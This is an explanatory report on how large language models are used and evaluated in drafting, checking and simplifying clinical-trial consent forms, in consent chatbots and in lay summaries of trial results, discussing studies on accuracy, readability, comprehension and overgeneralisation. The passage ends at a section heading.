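However, errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the software misreads the schedule of assessments, several statements in the same form will be wrong. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of a different task, shows how much this can matter. The study used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to read 488 consent forms at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and answer 21 questions about each form, covering whether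 and how the company could reuse participants' data.

GPT-4.1 answered 89.6% of the questions correctly. All 21 answers were correct for 186 forms (38.1%), compared with about 10% expected if errors were independent. The errors were concentrated in the other 302 forms, which averaged about three and a half wrong answers each.

Some of this clustering was by country. All 21 answers were correct for 32 of 39 Polish forms but for only 6 of 51 South Korean ones. Some of it probably arose because the team improved its instructions between rounds, which raised accuracy from 84.0% at the start to 92.1% on the last 104 forms. If errors in InformGen's drafts cluster similarly, more than 21% of its forms would be entirely correct on the fifteen facts, but a flawed form would typically have several errors. Once a sponsor had enough past errors to identify such a pattern, it could use the pattern to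 decide which forms need the closest reading.

### Using an LLM to check a form

GPT-4o marked most of InformGen's drafts, so the results depend on how well it agreed with human markers. On the rules for procedures and risks, it accepted more than 80% of what the human markers accepted and rejected more than 85% of what they rejected. In the sections on purpose and duration, it rejected a smaller share of what they rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was stricter than the human markers. But if a "positive" in their figures is a rule that the draft met, which is the natural reading, the low rejection rate means that GPT-4o was too lenient in those two sections. Few drafts broke those rules, so the rate may be based on only a handful of cases.

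GPT-4o accepted 84% to 96% of the facts that people judged correct and rejected 79% to 95% of those they judged wrong. Suppose a sponsor used a similar checker on 100 forms with 15 facts each, and 150 of the 1,500 facts were wrong. At the low end of both ranges, the checker would miss about 30 errors and flag 216 correct facts. At the high end, it would miss about eight errors and flag 54 correct facts. A reviewer could check the flagged facts much faster than 100 full forms, but would still need another way to find the errors the checker missed.

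The fact check is also impractical for a new trial, because GPT-4o compared the draft with a consent form that people had already written. Wang and colleagues suggest using the compliance check on new drafts, since it needs no finished form, but a draft with the wrong number of visits can pass it. A sponsor could instead have a model compare the draft with the corrected tables. The paper does not test this, and the model would miss any error that the person had left in the tables.

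Ethics committees might use LLMs in the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, compared three systems on the information sheets from six British trial applications. Each system answered the same 32 questions about whether the sheets met national standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was the most accurate and took about seven minutes per application, compared with 14 for GPT-4o and 23 for Microsoft Copilot. Two reviewers, who did not know which system had produced each answer, rated 77.6% of Claude's answers as very good. Six applications are too few to show how often any of these systems would miss a serious fault.

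*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Hokkaido University in which GPT-4o extracted the main points of a Japanese protocol and consent form ten times. With detailed instructions, it listed the same two benefits to participants every time. With an ordinary prompt, it listed between three and eight, which across the runs included compensation for health risks and a lower financial burden. The models also shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original cancer drug, so the shorter name refers to a different product. One person did all the marking, with no verified answers to compare against.

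The Boehringer Ingelheim study is much larger and shows a weakness that an average would not show. One of its 21 questions was whether the form contained any further restriction on reusing the data. GPT-4.1 found the restriction in ten of the 108 forms that had one, and reported one in 43 forms that had none. Its accuracy was 71.1%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 77.9%. With the last version of the instructions, accuracy rose to 83.7%. Amugongo and colleagues point out that restrictions have no standard wording and are difficult for people to spot too.

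If the model misses a restriction, the company could use data in a way that participants never agreed to, so experts check its answers. Producing those answers took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a manual review. Amugongo and colleagues did not measure whether the experts notice the model's errors. The experts also saw the model's answers while deciding on the correct ones, which may have made the model look somewhat better than it was.

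A committee's own staff may write part of the form. WCG, a trial-services company that also runs an IRB, describes in its *Technology Focus* how it uses Microsoft Copilot to add a short summary to consent forms that arrive without one. Copilot links each statement to its source, and a reviewer checks the summary. WCG warns that Copilot may still leave out necessary information or combine points in a confusing way. Because the committee is reviewing text it helped to write, the research team should read the summary as carefully as the committee would have read one the team had written.

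### What ethics committees ask about AI-drafted forms

Committees have begun to set their own requirements, which differ between institutions. *Who Is Responsible When AI Helps Write The Consent Form?* (2026), from BRANY, a US organisation that provides IRB reviews, describes official guidance as limited and warns that polished text can hide inaccuracies. BRANY's *AI Tools In Informed Consent* (2026) treats software that checks formatting or reading level as less risky than software that writes new content, which is what InformGen does.

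The most basic requirement is disclosure. University of Pennsylvania's *Researcher Responsibilities* (2026) tells researchers to document and disclose AI use in every part of the research process. Duke University's *Draft and edit with AI* encourages researchers to draft consent forms with AI and asks them to disclose this when the rules require it. The Pennsylvania guidance also says the consent form should inform participants about AI, including its limitations and whether they can decline its use. This makes sense for an AI system that will analyse their scans, but it is harder to apply to drafting, because the form is already written when patients read it and they can only decline to join the trial.

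Disclosure alone gives a committee reason to be careful but doesn't show it where to look, so committees also ask how the researchers checked the text. In *Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent* (Kusterbeck, 2025), the research consultant Lindsay McNair recommends asking where the tool gets its information. Adrian Zai, a co-author of *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025), a study on making forms easier to read, suggests also asking whether there is a process for verifying that the form has the right risks, benefits and procedures, whether a translated form is accurate and suited to the readers' culture, and whether the researchers have tested if people understand it.

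San Diego State University (SDSU) asks for a description of how the research team will review or validate AI output. According to SDSU's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research*, some AI-written applications explain why consent is important instead of describing how researchers will obtain it. Others contradict themselves from one section to the next because the researcher had the AI answer each question separately. A committee can spot both faults by reading the application, but to find a wrong number of visits it must also check the protocol. A sponsor using InformGen could make that check much easier by submitting the corrected tables with the form.

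A useful answer about validation would also give the share of forms that were entirely correct, for the hospital's own template and the version of the model in use. Even with an average accuracy of 90%, many of the forms could contain an error.

Committees also want to know who is responsible. Zai would have them ask who reviews an AI-generated form before participants see it, and whether there is a clear procedure for correcting discrepancies. SDSU warns that required elements may be missing, so the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study, must review the form. William Osler Health System, a hospital group in Ontario, requires researchers who used generative AI to tick a box in the online application confirming that they have reviewed the content for correctness, completeness and bias, and that they are accountable for it.

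The same question arises when a committee uses AI in its own review. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* quotes one of the scholars who have proposed LLMs built for IRBs, who asks who would be responsible if the AI missed something important. The accountability gap could occur here too, with the researcher relying on the committee's software and the committee relying on the researcher's declaration.

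Ticking a box doesn't prove that anyone has read the form or would notice an error in it. But Osler's declaration also requires researchers to confirm that they are "fully knowledgeable about the study protocol and procedures", which is a demanding standard if they take it seriously. If a draft form lists six visits for the arthritis trial, a researcher who has read only the draft has no reason to question it, but one who knows that the trial has nine probably will.

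## Making consent easier to understand: the UMass Chan study and consent chatbots

Even an accurate consent form can be too hard for many patients to read. Zai, Faro and Allison (2024), in *Unveiling readability challenges*, analysed 5,239 English-language forms from US trials that began between 2005 and 2024. The average form was 14 pages long and required a US 11th-grade reading level (about age 16). Universities such as Johns Hopkins and Yale recommend an 8th-grade level or lower, but 91% of the forms were above that. The share of forms at 10th-grade level or higher fell over the period, while the share above 8th-grade level showed no clear trend.

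These grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Participants must attend nine planned clinic appointments" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 10.7, close to the average for real consent forms. "You will come to the clinic nine times" scores 0.8. Changing "nine" to "six" would make either sentence false without changing its score. Zai and colleagues warn that readability formulas do not measure comprehension, which also depends on the layout, the reader's background, and the training and time of the staff who explain the form.

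The 2018 revision of the Common Rule, a US regulation on research with people, requires consent forms to begin with a short section of key information to help readers decide whether to take part. *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 76 of these sections using a different readability formula. The sections averaged a grade 9.6 reading level and the full forms 10.0. Although 42% of the sections met the 8th-grade target, compared with 14% of the full forms, 28% of the sections were harder to read than the form they introduced.

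### What the UMass Chan study measured

At UMass Chan Medical School, Shi and colleagues had an LLM write the key information sections of consent forms. They used Mistral 8x22B, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, and four study protocols that already had consent forms written by people. The model extracted facts from the protocol, rewrote them to fit a checklist for readable consent text, lowered the reading grade and formatted the result. An instruction alone didn't reliably produce text at an 8th-grade reading level, so the team added examples of easier and harder text written by ChatGPT.

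Eight evaluators, including physicians, clinical researchers and health informaticians, each compared Mistral's section for one study with the human version. They scored accuracy and completeness on a single scale from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (complete) and answered the checklist's 18 yes-or-no questions.

| Measure | Mistral | Human | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (0–3) | 2.88 | 2.63 | 0.16 |
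| Duration and procedures (0–3) | 2.50 | 2.38 | 0.56 |
| Risks and discomforts (0–3) | 2.63 | 2.38 | 0.32 |
| Benefits (0–3) | 3.00 | 2.57 | 0.10 |
| Alternatives (0–3) | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.99 or more |
| Readability (9 questions) | 76.39% | 66.67% | 0.26 |
| Understandability (8 questions) | 90.63% | 67.19% | 0.015 |
| Actionability (1 question) | 100% | 0% | below 0.001 |
| Reading grade | 7.95 | 8.38 | 0.77 |

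The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the P value is below 0.05. None of the differences in accuracy, readability or reading grade was significant. But with so few evaluators, only a large difference would have been significant, so the study does not establish that the two versions were equally accurate.

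Mistral's clearest advantages were in understandability and actionability, but the checklist measures less than those names suggest. The understandability score is based on whether the text contains certain statements, such as the study's purpose, its risks, the time it takes and any payment. The percentages correspond to 58 "yes" answers out of 64 for Mistral and 43 for the human versions. Mistral therefore included more of what a reader needs, but nobody tested whether prospective participants understood it.

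Actionability depends only on whether the text describes how a person gives consent, for example by signing. Most institutions' templates leave this out of the key information section, and Shi and colleagues attribute the human-written forms' score of zero to that omission. Adding one sentence to a template would close the gap. The team had also based Mistral's prompts on the checklist that the evaluators used for scoring, an advantage the people who wrote the existing forms presumably did not have.

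The evaluators were coauthors of the paper. They did not know which version the model had written, although Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's distinctive style may have revealed it. Two evaluators read each pair and their ratings tended to agree, so the evidence is closer to four independent comparisons than eight. Amugongo and colleagues credit the study with "significantly improved readability", but neither the readability questions nor the reading grade showed a significant difference.

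The four studies covered skin-to-skin care of newborns, mouth bacteria in people with respiratory infections, COVID-19 tests, and a digital health pilot in lung medicine. None was a conventional drug trial. The arthritis trial would be a harder test, because the model would have to select the important side effects from a long list.

In one of the four, an evaluator preferred the human account of the risks because Mistral had left out the common discomforts of a COVID-19 test, which the protocol did not mention. Whoever wrote the human form evidently knew about them and added them. Shi and colleagues estimate that an LLM could save up to 90% of the work of writing a form, but they did not measure the time people would need to find and fix such omissions.

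### When a better score means less information

One of the nine readability questions is whether the text "avoids mathematical calculations including comparison of numeric probability of risk". Suppose that in an earlier trial of the arthritis tablet, 12 in 100 people who took it felt sick, compared with 4 in 100 on placebo. A form that gave both figures would lose the point. It would earn the point if it stated only "Some people feel sick after taking the tablet", but readers then could not tell how common the sickness was or how much of it the tablet caused.

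The question is reasonable because many people find percentages difficult, and a consent form should not require them to do arithmetic. A writer can help by using the same denominator for both groups, as in "12 in 100" and "4 in 100", or by drawing a picture. But a model that follows the checklist literally may delete the figures, which would raise the readability score by giving the patient less information.

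This question is worth 11 percentage points of the readability score, more than the gap of about 10 points between Mistral and the human versions. Shi and colleagues report only total scores, so its effect is unknown. A company using such a checklist could guard against the problem by having a reviewer compare every risk figure before and after simplification.

Simplifying text can lower its quality in other ways. The review *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a test in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, simplified its answers about ear, nose and throat conditions. The answers became about 44% more readable but scored about 12% lower for quality. In another study in the review, however, ChatGPT lowered its reading grade from 12.16 to 7.50 while the quality stayed high.

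### Measured comprehension

The best evidence on whether easier forms improve understanding comes from a trial that used no AI-written text. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) started with a form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial. They wrote two shorter versions with tables, timelines and simpler words, then randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of the three forms. Participants imagined they were patients considering the trial and answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

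| Form | Reading grade | Correct answers | Named the most common risk | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (21 pages) | 10.7 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Medium (14 pages) | 6.0 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Short (3 pages) | 5.3 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

The short form had the lowest reading grade, but its readers did not do significantly better overall than readers of the long form. Readers of the medium form did significantly better than both groups. More readers of the short form wanted further information about the study's procedures, which suggests that the cuts had gone too far. A company that judged an LLM's forms by reading grade alone would choose the short form instead of the medium one.

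The last column shows why asking people whether they understood is not a reliable check. In every group, more than nine in ten people felt well informed, even though most people in one group could not name the drug's most common risk.

The medium form differed from the long one in length, wording and layout, so the trial does not show which change helped. The questions partly tested memory, and healthy survey participants may read more or less attentively than patients facing a real decision. Still, an LLM could help write such a medium form, and a sponsor could test it on readers in the same way before using it.

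Studies of AI and consent rarely do this. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* covers 33 studies, nearly all about consent to medical procedures rather than research, and very few were randomised trials. In one of these trials, patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than those who had only a physician's explanation. A vasectomy trial also reported better understanding, but this was the clinicians' impression. A knee surgery trial found that patients were less anxious, but that could also happen if they weren't told about something frightening. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials, mainly because patients and staff knew who was using the AI.

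### GPT-4's summaries of cancer trials

In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) asked patients about AI-written text. GPT-4 summarised 11 consent forms using two methods. The direct method summarised the whole form at once. The other first extracted the passages on required topics, such as risks and alternatives, and then summarised only those.

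Four clinicians rated all the summaries. Extracting first produced slightly fewer inaccuracies and fabrications, yet the clinicians preferred the direct summaries in 27 of 44 comparisons. Both methods tended to make errors when the prompt called for a topic missing from the consent form. Gao and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models to be helpful, so a model answers even when the source doesn't contain the information. A sensible precaution would be to tell the model to write "not stated in the form" in these cases and to have a person look for the missing fact, because the omission may be a fault in the form itself.

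Patients at a Boston cancer centre then read summaries of five trials, including BROADBAND, a research study they were being asked to join. An oncologist had reviewed and edited the text, and the patients read it after their consent discussion with staff. Thirteen completed the survey, and 11 said the summary had improved their understanding of BROADBAND.

This was a reasonable way to protect the patients, and it resembles how a hospital might use such a summary. But there was no comparison group, and nobody tested the patients on the content. The edited text was also not purely GPT-4's work. People who had just discussed the study might have given the same answer about a well-written human summary. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, people felt informed whether or not they could answer the questions.

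Later articles omit the size of the survey. *AI meets informed consent* (2025) reports that "over 80%" of participants understood the trial better, and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* repeats the figure, but neither mentions that this was 11 people.

*Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that certified professionals were generally more critical of consent forms simplified by ChatGPT than lay readers were. This may be partly because patients can judge whether a summary is easy to read but usually cannot tell whether it is correct.

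Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 1,335 multiple-choice questions from 91 consent forms. Staff could use a patient's wrong answers to decide what to explain again. On 97.9% of the questions, GPT-4's answer matched the one that most paid online readers chose with the form in front of them. The team examined the 78 most disputed questions. The readers were wrong on 27, GPT-4 was wrong on 17, and the form lacked the information needed to answer 18. The other 16 were ambiguous or came from forms in other languages. Readers disagreed most about contact details, how long the study would last and what the alternatives were. A person would therefore need to check the questions before anyone used them to judge a patient's understanding.

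### RESPECT, a chatbot for questions about a study

A patient may have a question that a summary doesn't answer. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about one study, a low-risk cognitive training programme at Stanford University for people at risk of cognitive impairment. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

The team wrote 36 questions and answers from the approved consent form, on topics such as eligibility, payment and risks. When someone asks a question, a filter first estimates whether the form contains the answer. If the filter accepts the question, the software finds the three most similar prepared questions and gives their answers to GPT-4o-mini, which writes a reply. If the filter rejects it, the chatbot shows an apology for not having the answer and a request to contact the study team. The software does not alert the team,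 so staff receive the question only if the patient asks them directly.

The team tested the chatbot with 36 reworded versions of the prepared questions, which it should answer, and 100 questions that it should refuse. Some of the 100 were ambiguous or rested on a false premise, and others concerned matters outside the form. The chatbot was also supposed to refuse any request for help with the decision itself, such as "Should I join?" For comparison, the team tested GPT-4o-mini with the whole consent form and no filter.

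| System | Refused, of 100 it should refuse | Answered, of 36 it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97 | 25 |
| RESPECT without the filter | 94 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the whole form | 90 | 36 |

The filter stopped three more unsuitable replies but blocked six more legitimate questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what patients ask. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unsuitable. At the rates in the table, RESPECT would answer one or two of those 50 and refuse about 290 of the 950 legitimate questions. GPT-4o-mini with the whole form would answer five of the 50 and refuse none of the legitimate ones. If one bad answer could lead someone to take a dangerous drug, 290 referrals might be worth it, if staff reply promptly. In a low-risk study, many patients would probably give up on a chatbot that refused so many questions. Giorgi and colleagues accept that the balance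 should vary with the risk, and the filter's threshold is adjustable.

The simpler system was also more accurate. Its answers to the reworded questions scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity to the prepared answers, compared with 0.71 for RESPECT. An LLM did the scoring, and RESPECT's refusals lowered its score. Prepared answers have a practical advantage because an ethics committee could read all 36 in advance. But GPT-4o-mini rewrites them for each reply, so the committee would not see the exact words patients receive.

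Five research staff rated the chatbot's replies, and most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. Replies to questions about results and payment got the lowest ratings. One reviewer noticed that the chatbot avoided giving the exact payment even when asked, and that it focused on brain scans, probably because the consent form did. No prospective participants used the chatbot. Giorgi and colleagues point to a randomised study of medical advice in which LLMs did well alone but did not improve the decisions of members of the public who used them. A consent chatbot could have the same problem, for example if patients don't know what to ask.

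### A voluntary decision and the investigator's conversation

The studies of consent forms and chatbots measured readability much more often than comprehension. None measured whether a decision was voluntary, and someone can understand a trial and still join only because they are afraid of disappointing their doctor.

| Study | Readability | Comprehension | Voluntary decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | Formulas | Not measured | Not measured |
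| Shi and colleagues | Formula and evaluators' checklist | Not measured | Not measured |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Formulas | 14 questions | Not measured, but participants said whether they would join |
| Gao and colleagues | Clinicians' and patients' opinions | Patients' opinions of their own understanding | Not measured |
| Giorgi and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Only whether the chatbot refused questions about the decision |

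An LLM could make a consent form easier to read but the decision to join less voluntary. "By joining, you can help people like you" is short, friendly and possibly true, but as a reply to a patient worried about side effects, it pressures her to join. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* summarises a 2026 article on this kind of nudging by LLMs. The article recommends that a consent system be neutral by default, that developers never instruct it to recruit, and that independent experts examine how developers have tuned it. It also recommends that ethics committees document the prompts and outputs. A committee that read only the consent form would not see an instruction telling the LLM to sound encouraging.

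The investigator or staff member who explains the arthritis trial can respond to the individual patient. Suppose a woman says she is glad to be getting the new tablet at last. She may have read that half the participants will receive a placebo, and might even answer a quiz question about it correctly, without realizing that she could be one of them. The investigator can ask what she would do if her pain got worse and she didn't know which tablet she was taking. If her husband answers every question for her, the investigator can arrange to speak to her alone. A chatbot that receives only her typed questions would probably miss both problems.

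These are reasons to expect the conversation to help, but none of the five studies tested it. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that a good discussion might remove the differences between their three forms. A poor one might do little, especially if the investigator is rushed or under pressure to recruit. They also point out that an ethics committee can review the form but not what staff say to each patient, and that staff often use the form as their script. Staff may therefore repeat a misleading sentence from the form in the conversation.

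A chatbot has some advantages in the consent process. *Consent-GPT*, an ethical analysis of consent to medical procedures, cites research in which patients spent longer on consent conversations with AI systems. Giorgi and colleagues suggest offering the chatbot before or after the conversation with staff, so that people who defer to doctors, or who want to seem like model participants, can explore the study with less pressure. The chatbot's replies can also be recorded and checked, unlike most of what staff say in a consulting room.

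*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, recommends that consent chatbots work from approved content, disclose that they are AI and pass difficult questions to site staff. The arthritis sponsor could follow the last recommendation by sending the investigator, with the patient's permission, the questions that the chatbot refused to answer. The investigator could then begin by addressing a concern such as "Will my doctor be annoyed if I say no?"

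## Summaries of trial results for the public

People usually read a lay summary, the public account of what a trial found, with no one to explain it, whereas a patient confused by a consent form can ask the investigator.

According to the European Commission, Article 37 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014) requires sponsors to file a summary of a trial's results that laypeople can understand in the EU's trial database. *Lay summaries for Phase I trials* explains that this duty covers every trial, whatever its phase, disease area or outcome, so a sponsor must file a summary even if the drug failed. If some of the arthritis trial's 30 hospitals were in the EU, its sponsor would have to file one.

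### What a lay summary must contain

In Annex V to the regulation, the EU (2014) lists ten elements:

1. the trial's title and identifying numbers
2. the sponsor's name and contact details
3. where and when the trial took place, its main objectives and the reasons for it
4. who took part, including numbers by region, age group and gender, and the entry criteria
5. the medicines under study
6. the adverse reactions and their frequency
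7. the overall results
8. comments on the outcome
9. whether the sponsor expects follow-up trials
10. where to find more information

A model can copy most of the elements listed in the annex from the trial's documents. For the overall results and the comments on the outcome, somebody has to decide what the trial showed and explain it in a few plain sentences. The annex gives little help with that. The European Patients' Forum pointed out in *Clinical trial results* (2015) that the annex lists the elements without specifying how, or in how much detail, to present them.

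An EU expert group's consultation draft, *Summary of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons*, advised sponsors to write summaries in neutral language, leave out promotional content and consider involving patients in writing and review. Good Lay Summary Practice is the fuller guidance. It covers planning, writing, translating and distributing the summaries, according to ECRIN's *Summaries of clinical trial results for laypersons* (2017).

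### The 2025 recommendations on using AI

In 2023, publishers released a large number of AI-generated lay summaries without proper human oversight, then withdrew them after serious concerns about their accuracy. Edwards (2025) recounts this in *Considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in the creation of lay summaries*, written on behalf of a working group from more than 15 organisations in the US and the EU. The members came from drug companies, academia and CISCRP, a non-profit that educates the public about clinical research. One of them, Malgorzata Sztolsztener of AstraZeneca, says in Informa Connect's *Guiding AI in plain language summaries for clinical trial results* that the group formed in response to such problems.

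The recommendations add AI to the existing process in four stages.

| Stage | Who does the work | What they do or check |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A model, with people choosing the source documents and writing the prompts | Process the study data, simplify technical details, keep terms consistent |
| Refinement | Medical writers and health literacy specialists | Correct errors, add context, check accuracy, ethics and suitability for the audience |
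| Quality control | The staff who normally do these checks | Compliance with privacy law, regulatory standards and ethical guidelines |
| Review and approval | Teams from several departments, with patient advocates or advisory groups | Clarity and cultural sensitivity, with AI perhaps helping with spelling and grammar |

The sponsor's experts should stay involved throughout, because they know why the trial measured what it did and how the statistics work. The group warns that a summary drafted only from a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov may lack necessary context. It recommends giving the model the protocol, the trial report, the consent form and tables of aggregate results, and having it cite the passages it used.

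The medical writer's job changes most, from writing the summary to checking that the model has interpreted the results correctly and kept every important nuance. The recommendations include a checklist for reviewers, which covers comparing facts and statistics with the source documents and looking for bias, misleading statements and oversimplification.

Patients mainly take part in the final stage. The group also suggests testing AI-written and human-written versions on patients for preference and understanding, then revising the prompts or the text. Testing understanding is more useful, because many people in the trial by Emanuel and colleagues felt well informed but could not name the drug's most common risk. Involving patients earlier would also help. If a patient representative asks at the approval stage why the arthritis summary never mentions tiredness, the sponsor can add a sentence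 only if the trial measured it.

The group wants companies to explain in plain words in each summary that AI helped to write it, what the AI did, and what part the sponsor, medical experts and patients played in reviewing it. Companies should also disclose if people did little or no review. The group quotes the part of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act that requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not mention the Act's exemption for text that people have reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A summary that went through all four stages would probably be exempt, so the company could choose whether to disclose the use of AI.

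The group warns that models may pick up a promotional tone from marketing text, yet its sample prompts specify "a compassionate and encouraging tone". One prompt also includes the heading "What does this mean for me?", a question that a single trial can rarely answer for an individual reader. However, the same prompts include instructions to mention the study's limitations and to say that the results may not apply to everyone.

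These recommendations come from experienced people, but the group does not report testing them. The 2023 episode is evidence that unreviewed summaries can be seriously flawed. It does not show how many errors the four stages would catch, or whether a company could safely drop one.

### How models broaden a finding

The recommendations mention oversimplification only as one item on a checklist. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured one form of it in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 LLMs, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to models available in March 2025, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles.

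In the study, a summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it drew a broader conclusion than the original text in one of three ways. It could turn a statement about a specific group into one about a whole category, without a qualifier such as "some" or "75%". It could put a past-tense result into the present tense, so that surgery that "was associated" with fewer cancers became surgery that "is associated" with fewer. Or it could turn a description into a recommendation.

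A summary of one trial should give what that trial found. A broader statement may still be true, since other trials may support it, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the conclusions were justified. In one of their examples, the original reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. It also specified most of the participants' other treatment. Meta's Llama 3.3's summary was that the drug is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes.

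The table shows what share of the models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20% had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model here except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. They also suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers. The working group's longest sample prompt ends with a request for factual accuracy. The wording differs from the study's,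 so it may not have the same effect, but a company could easily test its own prompt with and without that line.

Two other measures look more promising. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend having the model report results in the past tense and setting its temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to 0. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at that setting than at 0.7.

Claude's advantage is less clear than Peters and Chin-Yee suggest. They conclude that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, but 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions, twice the share among the original abstracts. They count ChatGPT-4.5's 41% as a significant difference.

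The comparison with people used expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises research for doctors. The human summaries did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overstated this odds ratio by reporting it as "five times more likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow faster than the chance. Llama 3.3's odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but 89% of its summaries had one, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many. The human writers were also specialists addressing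 other specialists. A company's press office might exaggerate more, and the study has no human-written lay summaries for comparison.

### From one result to "the drug works"

Suppose an earlier trial of the arthritis tablet reported that "among adults with moderate rheumatoid arthritis, average pain fell by 20 points out of 100 over 12 weeks with the tablet and by 12 points with placebo". A model asked to simplify this writes "The drug works", which omits six qualifications.

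| What the summary lost | What a reader may now believe | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | It would suit a teenager with arthritis | The physician, or a writer checking the entry criteria |
| Moderate disease | It helps people with severe arthritis | The physician |
| 12 weeks | It keeps working for years | The physician, or a patient who expects to take it for life |
| Pain | It also protects the joints or relieves tiredness | A patient, who may care more about those |
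| 20 points compared with 12 on placebo | It stops the pain, or caused the whole improvement | The statistician |
| "Fell", in one trial | It is an established fact that the drug works | The medical writer |

A medical writer who compared the two sentences side by side could find all six omitted qualifications. Deciding which to restore is harder, because a summary that keeps every qualification may be as hard to read as the original. A reasonable version would be: "In this study, adults with moderate arthritis had somewhat less pain after 12 weeks on the tablet than on placebo. The study did not test longer treatment or people with severe arthritis." The word "somewhat" reflects a judgement about whether an eight-point difference matters, and the physician and a patient might disagree.

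Quality control against Annex V would probably not catch the sentence "The drug works", because the summary has an overall result and could list the entry criteria correctly a few paragraphs earlier. A patient reviewer might usefully ask "For how long?" but could not answer that without the trial report.

The experts may instead miss it because they read general statements more narrowly than the public does. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees how widely one-sentence findings such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied, from only the people studied to all people. Laypeople took the unqualified statements more broadly than most scientists did, and found them more credible. A physician who knows the arthritis trial may therefore read "The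 drug works" as a statement about moderate disease over 12 weeks and let it pass, while members of the public may take it to mean the drug will work for them. It would help to ask reviewers what someone unfamiliar with the trial would conclude from each sentence.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 summary test on 2026 models. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues put their questions to two 2025 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated the unqualified statements as even more general and credible than laypeople did. That fits the earlier results, although the models were rating statements rather than writing summaries.

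Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" while acknowledging that there were no randomised trials. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (2026) found more general statements in LLM texts than in human ones. However, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with specialists at summarising a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation and found no significant differences, though it tested only one document, for a clinical audience.

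A sponsor could test the current model without waiting for a replication. It could have the model summarise 50 of the sponsor's past trials, then count the conclusions the model broadened, as Peters and Chin-Yee did.

### Model drafts compared with human lay summaries

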